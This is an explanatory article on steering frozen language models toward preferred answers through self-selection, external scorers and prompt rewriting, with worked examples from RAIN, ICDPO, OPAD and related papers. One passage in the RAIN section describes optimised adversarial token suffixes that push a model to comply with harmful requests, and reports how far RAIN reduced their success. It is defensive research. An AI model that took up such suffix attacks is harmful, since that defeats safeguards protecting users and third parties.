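# Aligning language models without fine-tuning: self-selection, external selection and prompt refinement

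## What does it mean to align a model without fine-tuning it?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process on the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during pretraining by training the model to predict a very large body of text. In ordinary generation, a token stays fixed once the model has produced it, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAIN*, so a poorly chosen word near the start affects everything after it.

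A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text rather than answering people. Given "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?", it may well produce a sensible reply, but it may also produce a second complaint in the style of a web forum, or advice to change the locks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Preference alignment aims to make the answers that people prefer more probable. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning-free alignment keeps the weights frozen, and whoever runs the model instead changes the input or selects among the outputs.

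### How fine-tuning uses preferences

Most preference data consists of comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch. A reward model turns such comparisons into a score: it is a model, trained on the human choices, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the common Bradley-Terry formula to connect scores with choices:

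P(answer A beats answer B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score means little on its own.

Developers also need to know how far they have moved a model from the original, which KL divergence measures. It is the average, over many answers drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the steered model to its probability under the original. The divergence is zero for an unchanged model and log 2, or about 0.69, for a model that drops half of the original's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest. This matters because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and may give high scores to poor answers from a model that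 has moved far from the original.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's weights in stages. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence kept the model close to its starting point. The model learned mostly the preferences of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that these represented human values in general.

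Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can serve as its own reward model. An answer's reward is given by how much more probable the answer has become than under the original model, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a badly trained reward model can do great damage to RLHF, while DPO has no such model to train.

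Researchers usually compare two systems by win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter fine-tuned model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71%. The 71% figure is an early measure of how far simple prompting fell short of fine-tuning, though the base model is now very old. The judge can also be a model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) counts a win whenever the reward model gives a system's answer the higher score, and many later papers use a strong language model as the judge. Win rates therefore depend on the quality of the judge, a problem discussed below.

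### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

Researchers most often cite cost as the reason for avoiding fine-tuning. RLHF requires human annotators and keeps four models or model components in memory at once (the model in training, a frozen copy for reference, the reward model and a value estimator), each with at least billions of parameters, as Li and colleagues note. This argument has weakened somewhat because adapter methods, which train only a small set of added weights, cost far less than full fine-tuning. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) concede this in a footnote to *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, but add that adapters still require data and access to the model.

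Access to the weights is a harder constraint than cost. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that most leading models are available only through an API that accepts and returns text. Customers cannot run PPO or DPO on these models at any price, because both methods need the weights.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already does well. After RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which they called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates, so developers can manage this risk. A frozen model avoids this kind of loss because its weights don't change, though a bad prompt or a bad scorer can still make its answers worse.

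Another reason to avoid fine-tuning is to keep the objective adjustable. Fine-tuning sets a single compromise, such as between brevity and thoroughness, for every user of the model. Mudgal and colleagues argue that such methods need little compute to run once trained but leave little room to adjust the objective afterwards, whereas a scorer outside the model can be strengthened, weakened or combined with another scorer for each request.

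### Three ways to steer a frozen model

Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, sort the existing methods into self-selection, selection by an external expert, and prompt refinement. They give this division in one sentence and do not define its boundaries, but it is useful because it separates the methods by where the judgement about a good answer comes from. The question about the deposit can illustrate all three. The wording of the examples below is invented.

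Under self-selection, the model that generates the text also judges it. Suppose a reply begins "Change the locks and". The software asks the same model whether the reply so far is harmful. If the model picks "harmful", the search goes back and tries another opening, perhaps "Start by writing to". RAIN, the method of Li and colleagues, works this way. People's preferences affect the search only through the wording of the evaluation question.

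In this literature, an external expert is a separate model or scoring function, not a human specialist. The frozen model generates several short continuations, the expert scores each one, and the software keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. One continuation may begin with threats and another with the tenancy agreement; a good scorer trained on human comparisons will favour the one that begins with the agreement. Controlled Decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, can work this way, using a prefix scorer that predicts from an unfinished answer the reward that the finished answer will get.

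Prompt refinement rewrites the prompt before the model answers. A rewriter might turn the question into "My landlord has not returned my deposit. Explain the lawful steps I can take, in order, and what evidence I should keep." The frozen model then generates one answer as usual, so no selection is needed. Song and colleagues give *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as an example.

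In practice, methods mix these approaches. Song and colleagues' own method combines a changed prompt with self-selection. It places demonstrations of good answers in the prompt, draws several candidates, and scores each by how much the demonstrations raised its probability.

Pan and colleagues instead classify methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding (the token-by-token generation of the answer). Prompt rewriting happens before decoding, and RAIN's search happens during it. Selection by an external expert can happen during or after decoding, because a scorer can judge fragments as the model generates them or rank complete answers. The survey also covers methods that leave the model frozen but fall outside Song and colleagues' division, such as editing the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while generating) or passing the finished answer to a separate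 corrector.

### Frozen does not mean that nothing was trained

Pan and colleagues count Black-Box Prompt Optimization as "training-free" alignment, although it involves training a model to rewrite prompts. To build the rewriter, Cheng and colleagues took prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt to ask for what made the preferred answer better. They then trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The phrase "without Model Training" in their subtitle is true only of the model that answers the prompts.

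Controlled Decoding involves even more training. For the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on human comparisons to obtain a reward model, then fine-tuned another copy into the prefix scorer. Of the three examples, only RAIN trains nothing, though it uses a small ready-made model to measure how similar two fragments are.

So "fine-tuning-free" is the more accurate term, and it describes only the answering model. This matters for the argument that these methods cost less, because someone still had to collect the human comparisons that the rewriter and the prefix scorer depend on, just as for RLHF. The developer benefits from being able to reuse these components across models. Cheng and colleagues ran one rewriter in front of GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others, and Mudgal and colleagues applied a prefix scorer to a base model that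 had not been used in its training.

A "frozen" model may also have been fine-tuned earlier. In Cheng and colleagues' main tests, developers had already applied instruction tuning or preference training to the models that answered. Li and colleagues tested both base LLaMA models and an aligned chat version. A gain on an aligned model shows that steering can add to fine-tuning, but not that it can replace it.

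### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Whether steering could replace fine-tuning depends on what fine-tuning does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%.

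LIMA is itself a fine-tuned model, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can work well with little data, but not that a model can be aligned without changing its weights. Li and colleagues went further, reasoning that if alignment only selects a part of what the model can already produce, this selection should not require new parameters.

There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF, high reward with a penalty on KL divergence, and give the distribution that meets it best:

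π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model, x the prompt, y an answer, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty; Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal aligned model reweights the original model's answers. We can't compute Z(x) directly because it is a sum over every possible answer, but we can approximate the reweighting by drawing answers from the frozen model and favouring those with high scores.

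The same formula shows that selection only multiplies probabilities the frozen model already assigns, so it is unlikely to help when good answers are very rare. If the model gives a good answer one time in 20, then 16 independent drafts contain at least one good answer about 56% of the time. If it gives one in 10,000 times, the figure is below 0.2%, and a better judge cannot raise it because the judge only chooses among the drafts. Training can build up a rare behaviour over many thousands of small updates, while a method applied at the time of answering has only a handful of drafts to work with. Prompt refinement is somewhat less limited, because a new prompt changes all the probabilities at once and can supply facts the model lacks, but the model must still know how to use them. All three approaches therefore require that the frozen model can readily produce good answers, as the hypothesis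 asserts.

Later experiments support the superficial alignment hypothesis for style but not for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling well beyond that. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

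One of their comparisons also gives some reason to doubt the original evidence. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge with the LIMA paper's own instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the questions. Win rates do not always mislead, since the judge's preference agreed with accuracy on the multi-step questions, but a judge that rewards a chatty style will make alignment look more superficial than it is.

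In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only a model's output layer and measured how much of full alignment this recovered. It was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but a gap remained on mathematics and truthfulness. Their definition of "superficial" is narrow, but the results fit the pattern Raghavendra and colleagues found. They suggest that aligning a frozen model is more likely to help it avoid harmful answers than answer difficult questions correctly.

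In the 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert agrees that training after pretraining mostly draws out behaviour already latent in the base model. But he rejects calling this training "superficial", because reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can produce long chains of reasoning and much higher scores, which on this view were within the base model's latent ability but still took training to reach.

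How much it takes is something that Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to measure. They define the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and restate the hypothesis as the claim that, for many difficult tasks, access to a pretrained model makes that program very short. In this form the hypothesis does rather well. Their base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, though, prompts alone gave modest gains, and the best score they could reach from the base model took around 5 million bits of added information. Once that model had been through its developers' post-training, anything beyond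 10,000 bits made little difference. (The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the effect.)

This implies that prompt refinement is much easier with an already aligned model than with a base model. The experiment provides less evidence about self-selection and external selection, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried prompts, small training sets and adapters, but none of their programs selected among candidate answers.

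## How can a frozen model select among its own outputs?

Self-selection depends on a gap between what a model tends to write and what it can recognise as good. When asked how to break into someone's computer, a model may recommend a keylogger, because web text contains such advice. The same model may well answer "harmful" if software asks it to judge that advice. Earlier researchers had used such verdicts as training data, in a variant of RLHF where a model replaces the human annotators. Li and colleagues reasoned that software could skip the training and use the verdicts while the model is still writing its answer.

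### How RAIN searches for an answer

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) builds an answer in pieces of a few tokens each, which Li and colleagues call token sets. Before it fixes a piece, it explores a tree of possible continuations. The root is the prompt plus the part of the answer already fixed. Its branches are candidates for the next piece, and further branches are candidates for the pieces after that. For each piece, RAIN records the probability p that the model gave it, a visit count n, and a value v, the average score of the explored texts that pass through it.

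Each round of the search starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every level, the software takes the piece with the highest total of

v + c·u, where u = p·√N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of visits to that piece and the other candidates for the same position. The value v is higher for pieces that have led to good text so far, while u is higher for pieces to which the model assigns high probability but that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and Li and colleagues used c = 2. In the first round no piece has a score or a visit, so the software takes the most probable one.

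We can apply this to the earlier example of the tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit, using invented numbers. The model gives "Change the locks and" a probability of 0.6 and "Start by writing to" a probability of 0.3. The first round explored the locks, and the model rated the text harmful, so the locks have v = −1 and one visit. The letter has v = 0 and no visits, and N is 1. For the locks, u = 0.6 × 1 / 2 = 0.3, so the total is −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4. For the letter, u = 0.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.3, so the total is 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The search therefore explores the letter next, although its probability is half that of the locks.

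If the letter then scores +1, its total rises to about 1.42, compared with −0.15 for the locks, and the search continues down that branch. This doesn't rule out the locks permanently, because their total rises slowly as N grows. If every visit to the letter scored +1, the search would return to the locks after 13 visits.

The model scores its own output. When the search reaches a piece of text with nothing after it, the software shows the model the text so far and prompts it to label the assistant's response (A) harmless, which scores +1, or (B) harmful, which scores −1. Some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for, so the software repeats the question with the labels swapped and averages the two scores. If a model always picks A, the two scores are +1 and −1, which average to 0.

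The software then updates every piece on the path from the root. If it has scored both "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense", the value of "Robbing is" becomes the average of the two scores. RAIN also uses each score to update siblings with a similar meaning, though with less weight. Li and colleagues multiplied the similarity by 0.2, so for a sibling with a similarity of 0.5, the score counts as a tenth of a visit. If that sibling had one visit and a value of 0.5, a score of −1 for the neighboring piece would lower the sibling's value to about 0.36.

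The paper is inconsistent about how to score unvisited siblings. Under the printed formula, such a sibling immediately receives the full score of −1, but the worked example beside it gives −0.5 for a similarity of 0.5. If the software follows the formula, one bad score can heavily penalize a phrase the search has never tried.

Each time the model judges a piece, it generates several possible continuations, and the software adds them to the tree. The software then rewinds to the root, keeping all the values and visit counts, and starts another round. If all the branches from a piece score badly and resemble one another, the software adds a new branch to make the options more varied.

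RAIN searches for a minimum number of rounds, then stops once the most-visited candidate for the next piece has a high enough value or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds. It appends that candidate to the answer and begins a new search from there. Visit counts are a safer basis for this choice than values, because a piece can have a perfect average after one lucky verdict but collects many visits only if its score holds up as the search looks further ahead. RAIN can't rewind past a piece it has already appended, so an opening that causes trouble much later in the answer can still get through.

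### What RAIN achieved

Li and colleagues tested RAIN mainly on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, using sensitive questions that may draw harmful answers. GPT-4 judged 82% of LLaMA 30B's answers harmless with ordinary generation and 97% with RAIN, while the model's helpfulness rate held steady.

The helpfulness figure matters because a model that refused every request would score 100% on harmlessness but help almost no one. Several of the paper's sample answers are plain refusals, such as the reply to a question about crashing a plane into a skyscraper. Others are more useful. When asked for a music producer's home address, the model declined but pointed to his official website.

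Larger models gained more. LLaMA 7B improved only from 64.4% to 69.3%, two GPT-Neo models with fewer than 3 billion parameters did no better than with ordinary generation, and the smaller models lost a little helpfulness. A likely reason is that the 7B models could barely distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. The tree search also seems to matter, since LLaMA 30B gained much less when it selected the answer it scored highest from 500 complete answers.

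Because GPT-4 is a language model, Li and colleagues checked its ratings against those of ten people from outside the research team. The answers came from LLaMA-2 13B and were shuffled so that the human raters could not tell which method had produced them. The human raters judged 89.5% of answers harmless with ordinary generation and 96.6% with RAIN. GPT-4's figures were 91.1% and 98.3%. GPT-4 rated slightly more answers harmless, but the gain from RAIN was about 7 percentage points in both sets of ratings.

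The same search can serve a different goal if the question changes. Asking whether an answer was truthful raised the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which Meta had already aligned by fine-tuning, from 69.2% to 74.1% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one case, ordinary generation produced the claim that the platypus has no backbone, while RAIN produced the correct answer that all mammals are vertebrates. Asking whether a film review was positive raised LLaMA 7B's share of positive reviews from 62.1% to 82.1%, a much larger gain than the same model made on harmlessness, perhaps because the tone of a review is easier to judge.

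RAIN also made some attacks less effective. An attacker can get a model to comply with a harmful request by appending a string of apparently random tokens optimised for that purpose. Against Vicuna 33B, such attacks succeeded 94% of the time with ordinary generation and 19% with RAIN. However, the attackers had optimised these strings against the model alone, and Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN would withstand an attack also designed to fool its self-evaluation.

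An ablation on LLaMA-2-chat 13B used the same kind of attack to test which parts of the search matter. Each refinement helps, but none is essential. The full method let 19% of attacks through. Removing the updates to similar siblings raised this to 22%, removing the extra branches as well raised it to 25%, and also setting c to zero, so that the search no longer favoured untried pieces, raised it to 27%.

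### In-Context DPO: reading a preference from probabilities

RAIN has to ask the model for a verdict. In-Context DPO (ICDPO), the method of Song and colleagues, works out a preference from the model's probabilities instead. It starts from Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal aligned model, here written π*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

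DPO uses this identity for training, while Song and colleagues use it to infer the reward from a model that is already aligned. Neither β nor the last term depends on the answer, so anyone who has both the aligned model and its original can rank answers by how much their probability has risen.

An aligned model normally comes from fine-tuning, which the method is meant to avoid, so Song and colleagues use in-context learning instead. They put examples of good answers in the prompt and treat the model with these examples as the aligned model, and the same model without them as the original. They justify this with an argument about attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. In a simplified form of attention, the examples contribute a separate term, much as a small update to the weights would. Real attention normalises over all the tokens in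 the prompt, so the separation is only approximate.

The score of an answer y is then

S = log π(y | examples, prompt) − log π(y | prompt)

By default, the software places two examples in the prompt and draws three candidate answers. It computes the log-probability of each candidate with and without the examples and returns the candidate with the largest S.

Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −20 with the examples and −22 without them, while answer B has −18 and −18.5. A's score is the difference, 2, so the examples made it about 7.4 times as probable. B scores 0.5, a factor of about 1.6. ICDPO returns A, although B is more probable both with and without the examples. B may be a stock reply that the model would give to almost anything, in which case its high probability is poor evidence that people would like it.

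Song and colleagues tested whether the subtraction matters. They had GPT-4 rank three candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, then compared its rankings with those of several scoring rules. Ranking by the difference matched GPT-4's rankings much more closely than ranking by only the probability with examples.

This is better evidence for S than the derivation, which relies on a large assumption. The identity holds exactly only if π* is the optimal model for some reward under the usual KL penalty, and nothing guarantees that a couple of examples will make a base model optimal in this sense. Song and colleagues also define the probability of an answer as the sum of its token probabilities, whereas the identity needs their product. If their code follows the printed definition, it ranks answers by a somewhat different quantity.

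In the first version of *ICDPO*, Song, Fan and colleagues (2024) also ran an experiment closer to the conditions of the identity. They applied the score S to models they had trained with DPO, comparing each model with its original from before that training. Ranking by S raised the average reward-model score in all six cases, by between 0.6 and 9.3 points. Because those models were no longer frozen, the result supports the scoring rule but not the use of examples as a replacement for training.

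A variant of ICDPO compares good examples with bad ones:

Ŝ = log π(y | preferred examples, prompt) − log π(y | rejected examples, prompt)

The two prompts also give different instructions. One asks for a polite, harmless, helpful and honest response, and the other for an offensive, harmful, helpless and misleading one. The model generates candidates from the prompt with the good examples, and the software uses the bad examples only for scoring. Using both prompts may prevent an answer from scoring well just for copying the layout of the examples, since both prompts share that layout.

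### How much the ranking contributes

Song and colleagues measured the effect of the ranking by removing it. They used a separate reward model to score answers on the helpful-harmless data, then averaged the harmlessness and helpfulness scores into a total. The reward model's scale is arbitrary, but higher totals are better.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −36.54 | −30.72 | −11.82 |
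| Examples, single answer | 18.89 | 55.18 | 63.80 |
| Examples, random pick of three answers | 18.09 | 56.97 | 63.73 |
| Examples, best of three by S | 25.56 | 62.27 | 68.81 |
| Examples, best of three by Ŝ | 28.48 | 63.69 | 71.16 |
| Best of three by Ŝ, with examples similar to the prompt | 51.56 | 69.66 | 73.59 |

On LLaMA-2, most of ICDPO's improvement came from putting examples and instructions in the prompt, which added almost 88 points. Self-selection added a further 5.3 points. The total was 62.27 with the ranking and 56.97 when the software picked one of the three candidates at random.

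A random pick from three answers should be no better on average than a single answer, so the 1.8-point difference between them on LLaMA-2 gives a rough idea of how noisy the table's figures are. Ranking by S gained 5.3 points on LLaMA-2, well above that difference, and a similar amount or more on the other two models. Contrasting good with bad examples added a further 1.4 points on LLaMA-2, which could be noise, and between 2 and 3 points on LLaMA and Mistral.

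For LLaMA-2, S improved only helpfulness, which rose from 16.72 to 27.49, while harmlessness stayed at about 97. The examples alone had apparently made nearly all the answers harmless, which left the ranking little to correct. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness may need only a change of style, whereas helpfulness needs more substance. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's style is easier to change than its reasoning.

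Choosing examples that resemble the user's prompt (last row of the table) helped the weakest model, LLaMA 7B, more than ranking did. It added 23 points to the total, compared with 7.5 for ranking by S. The software first finds 20 conversations whose endings share words with the prompt, then keeps the ones closest to it in meaning.

S also depends on the quality of the examples. Their answers came from LLaMA-2-chat, so ICDPO relies on preferences already trained into another model. When Song and colleagues used the much worse answers from the original dataset instead, the total for LLaMA-2 with S fell from 62.27 to −16.05. With those answers, choosing examples similar to the prompt lowered the total under Ŝ from −10.52 to −15.85. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the score fails when the preferred examples are not good enough or the rejected ones are not bad enough.

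However, ICDPO did worse with GPT-3.5's answers as examples, at 53.94, than with LLaMA-2-chat's, even though GPT-3.5's answers had higher reward-model scores. LLaMA-2-chat's text was easier for the base models to predict, which Song and colleagues think made it easier to imitate.

### Selection by agreement

A model can also select among its answers without any description or example of what people prefer, by choosing the answer that agrees most with the others. The idea comes from self-consistency, a method for mathematics problems in which a model solves the same problem several times and software returns the most common result. This works only if the software can tell when two answers are the same, and two letters to a landlord, for example, will hardly ever match word for word, even if they say the same thing.

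In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled answers, eight by default, in one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. They argue that judging whether answers agree is easier than judging whether they are right. In one of their examples, the answer is a list of names, and no two samples give the same list. The model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

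On TruthfulQA, this raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5, compared with taking the most probable token at each step. On school mathematics, it nearly matched an actual vote, with 90.2% correct against 90.4% for PaLM 2-L. Shuffling the order of the answers made little difference. However, accuracy on the mathematics test fell when the number of answers to compare rose to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting may be the cause.

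Selecting by agreement removes mistakes that appear in only a few samples, but it keeps faults that most samples share, such as flattering the user or repeating a misconception. The criterion is easy to change. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, overlap with an expert's summary rose further, from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard measure of shared words. The model was then selecting by a stated preference, much as RAIN does, but among complete answers.

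Two later papers criticise the method. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) objects that the extra prompt adds delay and may introduce the model's biases as a judge. Its alternative, aimed at reasoning tasks, compares compact representations of the answers, which requires training a few added tokens. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) argues that choosing a whole answer is too coarse for open-ended writing, where each sample may contain some good parts. In its method, the model writes a new answer from the parts that are consistent across the samples.

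Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a more formal version of selection by agreement. It gives each candidate a score for how well it compares with every other candidate, and returns the one with the highest average:

chosen answer = the y that maximises (1/N) · Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

Here N is the number of candidates and u(y, yⱼ) is the score of answer y when answer yⱼ serves as the reference. Suppose there are three drafts to the tenant, A, B and C, and the pair A and B scores 4, A and C scores 3, and B and C scores 2. Without self-comparisons, A averages 3.5, B averages 3 and C averages 2.5, so the method returns A. The scores can come from a count of shared words or from a language model that reads both answers.

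Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, mostly used a separate judge, so their main results are a case of external selection. But they also had two Llama 3 models judge their own answers on MT-Bench, with 30 candidates for each of its 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-4o scored the chosen answers out of ten. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 8.29 with ordinary generation, 8.35 when it rated each answer in isolation and returned the highest-rated one, and 8.52 when it compared each answer with the others. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 7.54, 7.60 and 7.80.

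These are small differences on a small test, but they suggest that a model chooses better among its own answers when it has something to compare each one with. Wu and colleagues say that models may be poor at rating an answer without a reference, or that averaging over many comparisons may cancel out individual mistakes. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Preference methods from 2025

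Most research on self-selection since then concerns answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses preferences, using a method called OPAD. Like ICDPO, OPAD compares a model's probabilities under two prompts and needs no outside scorer. One of its prompts contains a written principle, such as an instruction to answer in the manner of a charismatic poet, rather than the examples ICDPO uses. OPAD also adjusts the probabilities at every token instead of ranking finished answers, so it generates only one answer.

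At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token with the principle, p₁, and without it, p₀. OPAD then makes the new probability proportional to

p₁ · (p₁ / p₀)^(1/β)

The published formula also includes the ratio for the previous token, but as printed, this is the same for every candidate next token, so it cancels out. Suppose the principle raises the probability of "moonlit" from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves "bright" at 0.4. With β = 1, "moonlit" gets a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and "bright" gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The two words are now equally likely, whereas with the principle alone "moonlit" was half as likely as "bright". A smaller β exaggerates the principle's effect further.

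Zhu and colleagues report that OPAD matched or beat the methods they compared it with, both on general dialogue and summarisation and on tasks with a specific principle. The two 7-billion-parameter models they used, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments do not show that OPAD can align a base model.

Their derivation also assumes that the model without the principle matches people's preferences poorly, and that the principle describes those preferences well. Under these assumptions, which may not hold elsewhere, moving away from the model's usual behaviour is an improvement. If the usual behaviour is already good, or the principle omits something important, the same adjustment could make the answers worse.

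*PITA* (2025) uses no reward model, but it falls just outside self-selection because the judgement comes from a small separate model. That model is trained on preference feedback and adjusts the frozen model's token probabilities.

The tests of RAIN, ICDPO and OPAD all used models released in 2024 or earlier, many of which followed instructions poorly or often gave harmful answers. It is unclear how much these methods would improve a current model, which starts with fewer of these faults.

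## When can a model judge its own outputs well enough?

Self-selection works only if a model recognises a good answer more reliably than it writes one. People often do. For example, someone who couldn't draft a good letter to a landlord may still see which of two drafts is better. Language models sometimes do too, depending on the model and the task.

Whether a model can judge its own outputs well enough also depends on why judging should be easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes a computational gap, where checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as in Sudoku. A factual gap exists when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but can't reliably name the capital when asked. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognise great prose but can't write it. Deciding which answer people would prefer is closest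 to the aesthetic case, which is also the hardest to measure because there is no answer key. Most researchers have therefore worked with mathematics, puzzles and facts, and their results apply to preferences only by analogy.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that a judge brings by selecting:

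gap = J(answers after selection) − J(all answers)

Here J is the average quality of a set of answers, such as the share that are correct. If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and 70% of the solutions it approves are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives 25%. The gap is different from the judge's accuracy. If a model solves 95% of problems and approves everything it writes, its verdicts are 95% accurate but the gap is zero.

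Song, Zhang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from a range of base models, then had each model judge its own. On mathematics, small models such as Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing from this selection. Larger models did gain, and with some judging prompts the relative gain grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen 2 model they tried, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Sudoku grids are easy to check in principle, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check. Selection raised the share of small puzzles that Qwen 2 72B solved from 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen 2 models gained nothing.

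How a model is asked for its verdict also matters. Some medium-sized models gained nothing when they had to choose between "Correct" and "Incorrect" immediately, but they always gained when they wrote out their reasoning first. RAIN asks for an immediate choice between two options, so its verdicts may understate what the models could recognise.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked 14 models to pick the best of their own answers and compared these choices with random picks from the same answers. Only two results across four tests showed a statistically significant gain, both of about two or three points on trivia. Llama 2 7B's choices on the trivia questions were correct 20% of the time, compared with 37% for random picks. On MT-Bench, the test closest to ordinary preferences, the changes ranged from −0.51 to +0.19 on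 a ten-point scale.

These results are weaker evidence against self-selection than they first appear. MT-Bench supplied only 160 answers per model, too few to detect a small gain, and the strongest models improved slightly on nearly every test. The two papers' numbers differ less than their conclusions, since the gains in *Mind the Gap* were also often only a few points. Jiang and colleagues also found that models chose much better when the wrong answers were easier to spot, for example when the researchers had multiplied or divided a wrong number by 100, but models can rarely spot their own mistakes this easily.

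Being newer doesn't seem to make a model a better judge of its own outputs. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from the verdicts of a model from another family. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which their developers had trained to reason at length, the gain from self-judgement was close to zero.

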